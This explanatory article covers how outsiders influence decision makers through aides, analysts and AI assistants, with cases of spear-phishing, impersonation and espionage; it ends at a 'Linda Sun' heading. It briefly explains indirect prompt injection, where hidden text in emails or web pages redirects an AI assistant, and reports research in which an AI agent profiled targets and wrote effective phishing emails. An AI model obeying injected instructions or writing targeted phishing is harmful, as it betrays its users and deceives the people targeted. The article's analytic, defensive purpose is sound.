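# Influence on decision makers through aides, analysts and AI assistants

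## How information reaches a decision maker

Decision makers such as ministers, company boards and regulators make most of their consequential choices without reading the raw material behind them. Analysts, private secretaries, committee staff and outside advisers read it first, select what seems important, shorten it and lend it their credibility. AI assistants now do some of this work. They are products built on a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text), and they read, summarise or act on a user's mail, documents or web pages. Each such person or tool is an intermediary, and the series of intermediaries between a source and a decision maker is a briefing chain.

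Outsiders can influence a decision through a briefing chain without meeting the person who makes it. A foreign intelligence service may recruit an aide, or pose as someone the aide trusts. A company may pay for the research that an adviser cites. Someone may plant a web page, or hide an instruction in a document, in the hope that an AI assistant will pick it up. Briefing chains also fail when no outsider interferes, and interference can be hard to tell from an ordinary failure.

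### One document on its way up

In an invented case, a trade attaché at an embassy writes a four-page report based on a tip from a contact at a chemical works. The contact has heard from a colleague that the works may stop exporting an ingredient of a common antibiotic within the year. The contact has a mixed record, and the attaché puts the chance of this happening at about one in three. At home, the health minister has to decide whether to pay for a stockpile.

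An analyst in the ministry receives the report along with forty others that week and keeps six. She reduces its four pages to one sentence: a source with good access reports that exports may stop this year. She leaves out the colleague and the one-in-three figure. By putting the sentence in the ministry's own bulletin, she also vouches for it. The minister's aide takes two items from the bulletin, puts this one on top of the evening folder and writes "antibiotic supply at risk" across it. The minister trusts the aide, so the item's position in the folder acts as an endorsement. The folder is sixty pages long, so the minister asks an AI assistant to summarize it in half a page. The assistant writes that exports of the ingredient will probably stop. Nobody has put their name to that claim, but the minister relies on it because the ministry supplied the tool and its earlier summaries seemed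 sound.

At each step, an intermediary selected information, shortened it and vouched for it. Nobody lied, but the minister was told that a second-hand rumour was probably true when it had only a one-in-three chance of being true.

Information can pass through many people before it reaches a decision maker. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) trace the path to a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgment that US intelligence agencies produce together. A case officer decides whether to report what an informant said. Reviewers decide what to pass to analysts, analysts decide what to use, colleagues and superiors vet the result, and only some of the resulting reports reach the people drafting the estimate. Most of this loss is intended, but Friedman and Zeckhauser worry about "biased attrition", loss that systematically favours some kinds of information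 over others. They find an example in the US Army's scheme for grading human sources, which gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for its content. The number depends on whether other sources confirm the report and whether it fits what analysts already believe. Both grades therefore measure likely accuracy rather than importance, and a surprising report gets a worse mark for being surprising. Suppose one source reports that Iran is three years from a nuclear bomb, and an equally shaky source reports the same of Saudi Arabia. Analysts would be inclined to discard the Saudi report, though it is the one that could change their assessment.

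Decision makers do some of the filtering themselves, partly through the tasks they set. *Executives' Perceptual Filters* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) reviewed the research on what managers notice and how they make sense of it. It does not treat filtering as a defect, since a person who perceived everything without distortion would hear the coughs at a concert as loudly as the music. Filtering causes trouble when a leader's idea of what matters determines what the staff look at. Managers at Facit, which made mechanical calculators, wanted to know how serious a threat electronic calculators were, so they told their salesmen to ask Facit's customers. The salesmen kept reporting that customers almost unanimously preferred mechanical calculators, while the number of customers plummeted. On the morning of the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, a crew inspecting the pad for ice noticed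 very low temperatures on the solid rocket boosters. The crew did not report the cold, which made the booster seals fail, because temperatures were outside their assignment.

Even a staff with no such blind spots can mislead, because someone has to decide who reports to whom. In *Implementing Change*, the political scientist Amy Zegart retells an example by Bendor and Hammond about an imaginary intelligence agency where everyone is honest and passes on everything. Nine officers each watch one type of terrorist group in one region and report 1 if activity is rising and 0 if it is not.

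| | Linked to al-Qaeda | Linked to Iran | Linked to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Region B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Region C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A bureau chief alerts the director if at least two of the bureau's three officers are worried. If at least two of the three chiefs alert the director, the director alerts the President. The same answers from the officers can therefore lead to different outcomes, depending on how the bureaus are divided. If each bureau covers a region, only Region A's chief alerts the director, so the President gets no warning. If each bureau covers a type of group, the chiefs of the al-Qaeda and Iran bureaus both alert the director, who then warns the President.

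### Uncertainty absorption

The analyst's handling of the attaché's report is an example of what March and Simon (1993) called uncertainty absorption in *Organizations*, a founding text of organisation theory first published in 1958. This happens when someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on only the conclusions, so the doubts get lost. The next reader can no longer check the inference and can only judge the person who made it. The people who turn evidence into conclusions therefore gain influence, and they may be fairly junior.

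A second example that Zegart takes from Bendor and Hammond shows how much information can be lost when bureaus report only their conclusions. A director wants to know whether al-Qaeda-affiliated or Iran-affiliated groups are more likely to attack soon. Bureau A has evidence of plans for 10 of 50 al-Qaeda groups and none of 10 Iran-affiliated ones. Bureau B has it for all 10 of its al-Qaeda groups and 40 of its 50 Iran-affiliated ones. Both bureaus report, correctly on their own figures, that the al-Qaeda groups are more likely to attack. Yet the pooled figures are 20 of 60 for al-Qaeda and 40 of 60 for Iran, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A director who receives only the two matching conclusions will feel well supported in a view that the counts would have reversed.

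Even honest people have reasons to leave uncertainty out of what they report. Friedman and Zeckhauser show how judging analysts by their "batting average" can reward them for hiding doubt. In their example, an analyst believes that a ruler has a 60% chance of surviving the year. If she predicts survival and earns a point for being right, she can expect 0.6 points. If she instead states 60% and 40%, and earns the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Of 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994, Friedman and Zeckhauser found only 16 that put any probability in numbers, even counting phrases such as "close to even". A word like "unlikely" can mean a 10% chance or a 40% chance, and can rest on strong evidence or almost none. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that decision makers who do not hear how firm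 the evidence is have to guess.

A document can also include doubts without getting them across to the reader. The 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons opened with 42 paragraphs supporting its main judgment, that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, and gave the dissent a two-paragraph box. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that both the box and the difference in emphasis were hard to miss.

In January 2003, foam from the fuel tank struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch. NASA engineers assessed the damage and presented their findings on slides. The shuttle and its crew were later lost, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that information gets "rolled-up", abbreviated and simplified as it rises through a hierarchy, and that weak signals drop out. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism". A manager skimming it could take the title as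 reassurance about the shuttle, but it referred to the choice of test model. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the display of information, told The New York Times (2003) that a careful reader of the slides would have seen great uncertainty, including the fact that the foam was 640 times as large as anything NASA had tested. He thought managers were getting filtered executive summaries, which he described as "like a double filtering".

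Britain's dossier of September 2002 on Iraqi weapons drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which weighs intelligence for ministers. Lord Butler, who led the official review, found no deliberate distortion, as PBS (2004) reported, but called it a serious failing that the dossier lacked the committee's warnings about thin evidence. According to a news report that Global Policy Forum reposted, the review also concluded that the government's wish for a document it could use to argue its case had strained the committee's neutrality. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* quotes the review's finding that experienced readers would have seen the warnings in the original assessments, but the public could not have known of them. The case is therefore better evidence about how warnings can be lost when assessments are rewritten for the public than about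 ministers' own briefings.

All these cases come from inquiries into disasters. They show that doubts get lost in briefing chains, but not how often the loss does harm, because nobody holds an inquiry when a bad summary leads to a good decision. Starbuck and Milliken point out that NASA staff had bent the same rules and held the same kinds of discussion before earlier flights, and nobody called this a mistake when the shuttle returned safely.

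### What a summary cannot contain

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, sets a ceiling on what a chain can deliver. Let X be the state of the world, Y the document and Z the summary, and suppose that whoever writes the summary works from the document alone. Then X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, and the data-processing inequality holds:

X → Y → Z implies I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Z contains no more information about X than Y does. This holds for a language model and for any analyst, however skilled. The two sides are equal only if the summary keeps everything in the document that bears on X. A one-word summary can do this if the document is a laboratory certificate and the question is whether the sample passed.

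A reader who sees only the summary therefore cannot recover what the summariser left out by rereading it, or by asking an assistant to rephrase it or expand it without the document at hand. The reader has to go back to Y or find another source. Starbuck and Milliken describe headquarters staff at the Koppers Company who did this. A new computer system sent them long reports, full of errors, on the plants' stocks and output. The production schedulers could not wait for the reports, so they telephoned the plants every day.

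The inequality has limits as an argument against summaries. An analyst who knows the chemical industry adds knowledge that was never in the attaché's report, so the minister can learn more from her summary than from the report. A language model also adds material from its training, rightly or wrongly. In both cases the condition that Z depends on Y alone fails, and the minister may be unable to tell what came from the document and what the intermediary added. The inequality also applies to an ideal reader with unlimited time, whereas a minister with ten minutes may well learn more from a half-page summary than from the sixty-page report.

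### When an outsider controls the channel

Suppose that one warning in ten is true, and that an honest intermediary flags 90% of the true warnings and 10% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 warnings, the intermediary flags 90 of the 100 true ones and 90 of the 900 false ones, so a flagged warning has a 50% chance of being true. That is much higher than the 10% chance for warnings in general, but even a fairly accurate intermediary produces many false alarms when true warnings are rare.

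Now let an outsider who always wants the flag raised control the channel 5% of the time, at random. The outsider handles 50 of the 1,000 warnings and flags them all, on average 5 true and 45 false. The honest intermediary handles the other 950 and flags 85.5 true and 85.5 false. Altogether 90.5 of 221 flagged warnings are true:

P(true | flag) = 90.5 / (90.5 + 130.5) ≈ 41%

A minister who does not know about the outsider cannot make that correction and will keep reading each flag as an even chance. In terms of the inequality, the honest flag removes about 0.21 of the minister's initial 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the compromised flag removes about 0.18.

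An outsider might instead want to suppress warnings. If the outsider again has control 5% of the time and raises no flags during it, the true warnings that go unflagged rise from 10 in 1,000 to 14.5 in 1,000. A flagged warning still has a 50% chance of being true, so a minister who checks how past flags turned out will find nothing wrong. Both cases assume that the outsider's control falls on warnings at random and that the minister has no independent channel for comparison. An outsider who controlled only the few most important warnings could do a lot of harm without changing these averages much.

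### Deception and theft

Spear-phishing, one kind of attack on briefing chains, is the sending of a deceptive message written for a particular person, usually to obtain access or information. The sender typically poses as somebody the recipient has reason to answer, such as a colleague or a journalist. Ordinary phishing messages go out in bulk and are not tailored to each recipient.

Indirect prompt injection targets the AI assistant. An attacker places text in material the assistant will read, such as a web page or an email, and the assistant treats that text as an instruction, although its user never gave it. This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the document as one body of text and does not reliably distinguish them. The attack is called "indirect" because the attacker never needs to use the assistant.

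Either attack can cause an integrity failure or a confidentiality failure. In an integrity failure, the decision maker receives false or slanted information, as with the outsider's flag. In a confidentiality failure, private information reaches someone who should not have it, though everything the decision maker reads may still be accurate. A confidentiality failure can lead to an integrity failure, as when an intruder who has been reading an aide's mail starts sending messages from the aide's account.

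Most documented cases are thefts of information. Proof that an attack changed a decision is rarer, partly because thefts leave clearer evidence. Investigators can find a theft in server logs or see the stolen papers in print. To prove that false information changed a decision, they would have to show what the leader would have decided without it, and leaders seldom leave a record of that.

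## Phishing through aides, advisers and known contacts

The people around a leader see much of what the leader sees, and the leader has good reason to open their messages. In October 2026 hackers broke into the mailbox of a district office manager in the CDU, the party of Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. They used it to send fraudulent messages to 6,500 recipients, including Merz, according to ntv's *Hacker kapern CDU-Konto und schicken Pishing-Mail an Merz* (2026). This was ordinary bulk phishing, but Merz had less reason to distrust it than an email from a stranger, because it came from the real account of somebody in his own party.

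Contacts are also often easier to attack than the leader. A ministry manages the phones and accounts it issues, but it has little say over an aide's private phone and none over the email of an unpaid adviser or a spouse. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) warned that impostors posing as senior officials had approached those officials' relatives and personal acquaintances. According to heise online's *Signal attacks*, the German parliament's IT department cannot manage members' devices as fully as a company would, because the constitution gives members a free mandate, which makes them independent of instructions.

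Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV) and cybersecurity authority (BSI) warned in *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026) that an intruder who gains access to a single messaging account may be able to use its group chats to compromise a whole network. Even a careful minister can therefore be exposed by one careless colleague in a shared chat.

### Stolen campaign papers

In March 2016 John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email at his personal address that looked like a security alert from Google. One of several aides with access to the account noticed the alert and asked the campaign's technical staff about it. Charles Delavan, a member of that staff, replied that the email was legitimate and that Podesta should change his password immediately. He included the address of Google's real password page, but somebody followed the link in the fake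 alert. Delavan later told The New York Times that he had recognized the attack and had meant to type "illegitimate".

The attackers had posed as Google, and the reply from the campaign's own staff then made the email more credible. The reply was also a small case of uncertainty absorption. Delavan passed on his conclusion without his reasons, so the aide could not see that it contained a typing error. One sentence about what looked wrong with the email would have exposed the mistake.

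In July 2018 US prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democrats and alleged that they had taken more than 50,000 of Podesta's emails. WikiLeaks had begun publishing his correspondence in October 2016, a month before the election. Russia denied interfering. The theft breached confidentiality, but there is no public evidence that the intruders altered anything Podesta or Clinton read. Nobody has been able to settle whether the publication changed the election result, because the emails came out among so much other campaign news.

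The hackers who stole papers from Donald Trump's campaign in 2024 started with someone further from the candidate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for 'Hack-and-Leak' Operation*, three employees of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its armed forces, got into the personal accounts of people associated with the campaign. In court documents cited in CyberScoop's *U.S. government charges three Iranians in Trump campaign hack*, prosecutors allege that in May the hackers entered the email of a former, informal political consultant to the candidate and used it to get into a campaign official's personal account. Prosecutors do not name the consultant, though the details fit what Roger Stone, a long-time Trump associate, has said about his own accounts. According to The Record's *US charges three Iranians allegedly behind Trump campaign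 hack*, the hackers breached five formal and informal advisers in all, and wrote to some of their targets from accounts they had already taken over.

The consultant may have had no post in the campaign, but people there knew his name. An organisation that protected only its employees' work accounts would have missed both steps of this attack.

The hackers obtained campaign documents and emails, including research on possible vice-presidential candidates. On 27 June, the day of the first debate between Trump and Joe Biden, they sent what they described as Trump's debate preparation to two people they believed to be on Biden's campaign. They tried a third person on 3 July. The Justice Department says none of the three replied. The hackers next offered material to journalists, and The Record reports that one reporter published the research file on JD Vance, Trump's running mate, in September.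 No decision by either campaign is known to have changed.

The U.S. Department of Justice stresses that these remain allegations, and Iran's mission to the United Nations has repeatedly denied interfering in the election. The stolen emails may still be useful to whoever holds them. At the end of June 2025, hackers using the same pseudonym threatened to release about 100 gigabytes more, according to Axios' *Iran-linked hackers threaten to release emails stolen from Trump associates*. They said the emails involved Stone and Susie Wiles, who was by then the White House chief of staff. A spokesperson for the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA called the threat "digital propaganda" and the material unverified.

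### The Signal campaign against German politicians

In the winter of 2025–26, politicians, officials, soldiers and journalists in Germany began receiving messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, from accounts posing as the app's support staff. As BfV and BSI explained in February 2026, the attackers persuaded people to give them access and did not exploit a flaw in the app. They could then see the victim's contacts, read new messages in private and group chats, and write in the victim's name. In one variant the victim kept using the account as before and usually noticed nothing.

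The attackers first used the messaging service's name to gain trust, and after a success they could use the victim's name. Reuter (2026) reported in *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* that security researchers at Amnesty International found more than 13,700 phone numbers in the attackers' database in January. The researchers also concluded that the attackers collected the contacts of everyone who fell for a message and wrote to those contacts next.

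Bernhard and Hock's *Signal Phishing Attack* documents the takeover of an account belonging to Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service. Some of his contacts afterwards received a fake group invitation in his name. Bill Browder, a financier and critic of the Kremlin, has said he was also a victim. It is less certain which politicians were affected. Steiner's *Comment* lists Julia Klöckner, the president of the German parliament, and the ministers Karin Prien and Verena Hubertz as reportedly affected. The magazine Der Spiegel, citing government sources, put the number of compromised accounts in political circles at about 300. But no authority had confirmed any names when the Associated Press reported on the case in April, in SecurityWeek's *Germany Suspects Russia Is Behind Signal Phishing That Targeted Top Officials*. Klöckner's spokesman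 would neither confirm nor deny the report about her, according to Arab News' *German parliament speaker targeted in phishing attack*.

Klöckner's account matters because she belongs to a Signal group of the CDU's leadership that includes Merz. The Insider's *Hackers breach Bundestag president Julia Klöckner's account on Signal, Der Spiegel reports* notes that it was unclear whether the attackers got into that chat or what they took from it. Officials examined Merz's phone and found no sign of compromise, but the attackers could have read the chat through Klöckner's account without accessing his phone.

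Most of the evidence on who was responsible comes from intelligence services. Dutch services blamed "Russian state hackers" in March 2026. The same month, the FBI and CISA attributed the campaign to Russian intelligence in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026). In June, they named officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and others working for the Russian military in *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). The German government suspected Russia but had made no official attribution as of early May.

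Bernhard and Hock observed in March that none of the authorities had published evidence. In their own investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, Bernhard and Hock found a Russian hosting company and a phishing tool that a seller had advertised on Russian hacker forums for $690. They found no direct proof of state involvement. The cheap tool is weak evidence either way, because criminals could run the same campaign. The choice of targets points to espionage, and BfV and BSI gave it as their reason for thinking a state was probably behind the campaign. Moscow has repeatedly denied involvement. In September, German prosecutors were still investigating suspected espionage (Bernhard, 2026, *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche*).

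The decisions known to have followed from the campaign so far concern security. heise online's *Digital Sovereignty* describes a letter in which Klöckner urged members of parliament to move to another messaging app, Wire. Signal announced extra warnings about unknown contacts. Nobody has shown that the attackers changed a political decision, but the victims may not be able to rule it out. Issel and Dom's *Germany suspects Russia of Signal phishing attacks targeting politicians* reports that Konstantin von Notz, deputy chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, said no one could be certain whether members' communications still had their integrity.

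The attacks continued after the FBI seized 26 web addresses in June. Hock (2026) reports in *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* that about half a dozen journalists received Signal messages in the name of a German colleague in November 2026. The same campaign had already reached lawyers, journalists and a member of parliament in France. One of the lawyers received a message that seemed to come from a good friend with whom he often talked about politics. The senders wanted access to the recipients' Telegram accounts, and it is not known whether they got it.

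### Impostors in the name of Wiles and Rubio

An impostor can use a trusted person's name without controlling that person's account. In May 2025, news broke that someone claiming to be Susie Wiles had been texting and calling senators, governors and business executives. *FBI probes efforts to impersonate one of Trump's most powerful advisers*, by Collins and Treene, reports that Wiles is often in touch with lawmakers who need to reach the president. Her name was useful to the impostor because ignoring a message from her could mean ignoring the White House.

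Wiles believed that someone had hacked the contacts on her personal phone, according to a newspaper account in Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Officials Say Wiles Impersonation Raises Red Flag* (2025). Trump told reporters that "they breached the phone", SecurityWeek reported. The impostor could learn from the contact list whom Wiles knew and how to reach them, though it contained no policy secrets. Anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that the FBI had informed the White House it did not believe a foreign nation was behind the scheme, according to Legal Insurrection's *FBI Investigating Scheme to Impersonate Trump's Chief of Staff* (2025). No public report ties the messages to a changed decision. FBI agents later briefed congressional staff on securing their phones, but Senator Ron Wyden thought the advice too weak, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

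A few weeks later someone opened a Signal account in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of the five, using AI to imitate Rubio's voice. CBS News reported this from a State Department cable it had obtained (*"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*). Fortune (2025) reported that the cable did not identify the recipients, and Goldman (2025) knew of no public evidence that the messages had fooled any of them. The five were decision makers, so a successful message would have bypassed the briefing chain.

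The two cases are part of a longer series. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been posing as senior officials since April and could use contact details from one official's account to approach others. By December it had dated such activity back to 2023. Some impostors asked for money, which suggests ordinary fraud. Others asked about trade and security negotiations, offered meetings with the president or requested an introduction to someone the recipient knew. The warning does not attribute the activity to any country, and several unconnected groups may be responsible.

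### What a false colleague can learn and suggest

In October 2022 a suspected North Korean spy emailed Daniel DePetris, an American foreign affairs analyst, to commission an article. The sender posed as Jenny Town, the director of 38 North, a think-tank project on North Korea. When DePetris contacted Town with some questions, he learned that she had not requested an article. This account comes from a Reuters investigation, published in Insurance Journal as *North Korean Cyber Spies' New Tactic*, that draws on cybersecurity researchers, five of the people targeted and the emails.

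Hackers from this group, which researchers call Kimsuky or Thallium, had previously tried to steal passwords or sent malicious software, but now some of them simply asked for analysis. Microsoft's researchers said "multiple" experts on North Korea had given information to one of the group's accounts. Town said some analysts had handed over full reports or manuscript reviews before they realized what had happened. About three weeks after DePetris got the false commission, someone used his name to ask other people to review a manuscript. North Korea's embassy in London did not respond to Reuters, and the country has denied involvement in cybercrime.

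The operators obtained the experts' own judgment. James Elliott of Microsoft thought this was quicker than breaking into an account and searching the mail, and the operators did not have to interpret what they found. Researchers cited in the Taipei Times version of the report said that these experts influence governments' policy toward North Korea. Their private views could therefore help Pyongyang anticipate what those governments would do, even if the experts revealed no secrets.

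Ideas could also have passed the other way through the same contact, from the sender to the adviser. One question in the emails was whether a "quieter" approach to North Korean "aggression" might be warranted. An adviser who spends a week on that question, for someone they believe is a respected colleague, may start to treat a quieter approach as a serious option and mention it to officials. The salesmen at Facit had shown how much depends on what people are asked to look into. A request for comments on a draft goes further, because the expert then reads the sender's own argument.

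The evidence shows only that the senders collected experts' views. The question about a quieter approach is poor evidence of an attempt to promote one, because a government trying to learn how its adversaries think would ask it anyway. DePetris thought the North Koreans wanted candid views to understand where US policy was heading. No published evidence shows that the emails changed an expert's opinion or a government's policy. Such an effect would be very hard to detect, since an expert who had been nudged would probably remember the conclusion as their own.

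### How well AI-written phishing works

Tailoring a message used to take an attacker's time, which limited how many people one attacker could approach. Language models remove much of that work, though automated tailoring predates them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Seymour and Tully used older machine-learning methods to write messages based on people's social media posts, and got between 30% and 66% of recipients to click.

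The most quoted figures now come from late 2024. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 volunteers through campus flyers and university mailing lists and randomly assigned them to four groups.

| Group | What its members received | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An adapted spam email that mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
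| Human experts | One email for the whole group, offering a research collaboration | 54% |
| AI | An individual email, based on what an AI agent had found about the person online | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with a person stepping in where needed | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 members. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fits the result, is 35% to 72% for the AI emails and 4% to 30% for the control email. These ranges do not overlap, so the AI emails' advantage over the control email is unlikely to be chance. The tie with the experts is much less informative, because with groups this small the AI could have been much better or worse than the experts and still have matched them in this test.

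The tasks also differed, because the experts wrote one email for everyone in their group while the AI researched each recipient. An expert who spent an hour on each volunteer might have beaten the AI. But few attackers could do that for thousands of people, so the more important result may be that the AI did this research automatically. The information it gathered was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers.

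Heiding and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had written the emails, as a defence. It caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails, a filter that wrongly flags one in ten, enough to be a nuisance in a minister's office, would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of them.

The models in this experiment are now more than two years old, and current ones are far more capable. The newer studies do not update the click rate, because they asked people to judge emails instead of observing whether they clicked. The most useful of these studies for aides and advisers is *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026). It showed 180 working adults in the United States AI-written phishing emails with varying amounts of personal detail, and collected 1,436 valid evaluations. With each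 step up in personal detail, the odds that someone would express an intention to click rose by 28%. If 20 people in 100 expressed that intention at one level, about 24 in 100 would at the next.

That is a modest effect, and it comes from a survey whose participants knew that the emails were simulated. Two other findings are more relevant to a leader's staff. Messages from a named person who mentioned one of the participant's coworkers did better than messages from a department, though Francia and colleagues found this only in an analysis they added afterwards. And when an email contained more personal detail, people who did not intend to click were more likely to delete it and less likely to report it. If staff behave the same way, the security office will be least likely to hear about the most personalised emails, and the next aide to receive one may get no warning.

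*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) similarly found that its 70 online participants were less suspicious of AI-written emails than of real phishing examples. Suspicion of the AI-written emails was lower when they were more personalized (a correlation of −0.49) and when the sender seemed more credible (−0.44).

### From volunteers to officials' staff

Several features of the 2024 experiment probably pushed its click rates up. The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they expected unfamiliar messages about their field. They had also given the researchers their affiliation and field of work. A student risks little by clicking on an offer of research collaboration and might gain from it. A private secretary who handles confidential papers has more to lose and has probably had training.

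Other tests give lower figures. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that about 9% to 20% of people fall for phishing in controlled simulations. These simulations differ in their messages and in what they count as a failure, so the gap between 20% and 54% does not measure how much more careful employees are than students.

Other differences favour the real attackers. The Iranian and Signal attackers allegedly sent messages from the hijacked accounts of people their targets knew, and in other attacks North Korean hackers have built up trust over weeks before asking for anything. The experiment used neither method, so it is hard to say whether 54% is too high or too low for a determined attack on a minister's aide. The ranking of the emails is more likely than the rates to hold for officials' staff, because the later surveys also found that personal detail and a credible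 sender help.

Risk assessments have nonetheless used these rates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* cites the 54% and describes the 12% as the success rate for traditional attacks, although the 12% comes from one adapted spam email sent to about 25 volunteers. Both figures also measure clicks rather than break-ins. In the Signal campaign, for example, victims had to take a further step before the attackers could get into their accounts.

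The Signal campaign doesn't provide a better rate either, because nobody has published how many officials received a message and how many of them complied. Dividing the 300 German political accounts by the 13,700 phone numbers would give about 2%, but the phone numbers were those in the attackers' database in January, and not all of them were German. The 300 is a press estimate from April for one group of victims in one country.

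For an office, the rate for one person may matter less than the number of people. If each of n staff members independently has a probability p of clicking, then:

P(at least one clicks) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In an office of ten, a 20% click rate gives an 89% chance that somebody clicks, a 9% rate gives 61%, and a 2% rate gives 18%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which real colleagues do not. Someone who recognizes the message can lower the risk by reporting it, instead of just deleting it, so that the others are warned. An AI assistant may also read a shared mailbox, and an attacker can target it with indirect prompt injection.

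Click rates do not measure how susceptible people are to the North Korean approach, because in some of these exchanges the operators never sent a malicious link or file. The analysts who wrote reports for an operator posing as a colleague could have passed every phishing test their employers set.

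## Secret agents and false sources among aides and analysts

Unlike the North Korean operators, who had to pretend to be their targets' colleagues, an agent on a leader's staff is a real colleague, with a pass to the building and a good reason to read the mail. An aide who secretly serves another government can report what the leader sees and keep things from the leader. A disloyal analyst can slant assessments. Even when everybody on the staff is loyal, an analyst may believe a source who is lying.

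People tend to call it "influence" whether an agent changed what the leader saw, what the leader did, or only what outsiders learned. The evidence for these effects is very uneven.

### Günter Guillaume

In 1956 the Stasi, East Germany's state security ministry, sent Günter Guillaume and his wife Christel to West Germany to infiltrate the Social Democratic Party. In *Günter Guillaume*, his biographer Michels describes his career as a party functionary in Frankfurt. Guillaume entered the chancellery in 1969 and joined Chancellor Willy Brandt's personal staff in 1972, according to Willy Brandt Biography's *Guillaume, Günter*.

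Brandt learned in May 1973 that Guillaume might be a spy but kept him on for almost a year, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Guillaume Affair (April/May 1974)*. Security officials had asked the chancellor to carry on as usual while they gathered evidence. That summer Brandt took Guillaume on a family holiday to Norway, where the aide handled the chancellor's telex messages. Police arrested Guillaume on 24 April 1974, and Brandt resigned two weeks later.

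Guillaume helped to organise Chancellor Brandt's travel and his dealings with the party, so he had some say in who reached Brandt. Nobody has shown that he used this access to steer policy. His known work for the Stasi was passing information to East Germany.

The exposure of Günter Guillaume, the Stasi's spy in Chancellor Willy Brandt's office, had a much larger effect than anything he is known to have done there. It led to Brandt's resignation, which Münkel, a historian of the Stasi, calls the "unintended" fall of a chancellor. East Germany had not wanted Brandt to fall, because he was pursuing better relations with the East. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, later wrote that the Stasi had paid an opposition member of parliament to help Brandt survive a no-confidence vote in 1972. If so, the Stasi intervened in West German politics more effectively with that bribe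 than through Guillaume.

### Jian Guo

On 30 September 2025 a court in Dresden sentenced Jian Guo to four years and nine months in prison for spying for China. Guo had been an assistant to Maximilian Krah, who sat in the European Parliament for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). Oberlandesgericht Dresden's *Urteil im Verfahren gegen Jian G. und Jaqi X. wegen Geheimdienstlicher Agententätigkeit* (2025) states that the judges were convinced he had worked for a Chinese intelligence service since 2007. They found that he had spied on Chinese dissidents, collected information about the AfD and, as Krah's assistant, gathered information about the European Parliament's work. Guo told the court that he had never worked for a Chinese service.

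Krah testified that his whole team, including Guo, could read his email and documents because he hated administration and had delegated it, according to DW's *Germany* (2025). Guo was the last person in the office at night and answered messages at all hours. He kept such careful notes that he could recall details of team meetings the others had long forgotten. Any member of parliament would value an assistant like that, so these habits gave Krah little reason for suspicion.

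DW reported after the verdict that in early 2024 Guo took Parliament documents, some marked as sensitive, to China on a USB stick and handed them to an intelligence officer. ICIJ's *Purported dissident who monitored Chinese activists in Germany convicted of espionage* reports that he leaked hundreds of documents.

It is much less clear whether Guo influenced Krah. The two had been friends since about 2015, when Guo's firm hired Krah as its lawyer. After a trip to China in 2019, Krah defended the telecommunications company Huawei and wrote that security concerns about it were a pretext. He also tried to persuade AfD members of the German parliament to reconsider their hard line on China. Mareike Ohlberg, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told DW that Chinese services try to steer politicians, but that it was unclear whether they had done so here. Guo may have shaped Krah's views,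 or he may have sought out a politician whose views already suited China.

The judges did not need to decide whether Krah would have spoken or voted differently with another assistant, and the verdict leaves that question open. The offence in German law consists of working for a foreign intelligence service to supply it with facts, objects or findings. Krah testified that he knew nothing of Guo's covert activities. Prosecutors are investigating him separately on suspicion of bribery and money laundering in connection with Chinese payments. He has described his payments from Guo as a lawyer's routine fees. In *Weitere Ermittlungsmaßnahmen im Verfahren gegen AfD-Abgeordneten* (2026), the Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Dresden, the prosecutors' office in charge, stressed that the presumption of innocence still applied.

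Krah complained that counterintelligence officers had watched Guo for four years without warning him. Brandt was warned about his aide, but kept him in place to help the investigators. If Krah is right, the authorities in both cases let a suspected spy keep his access to a politician's papers while they gathered evidence.

### Linda Sun

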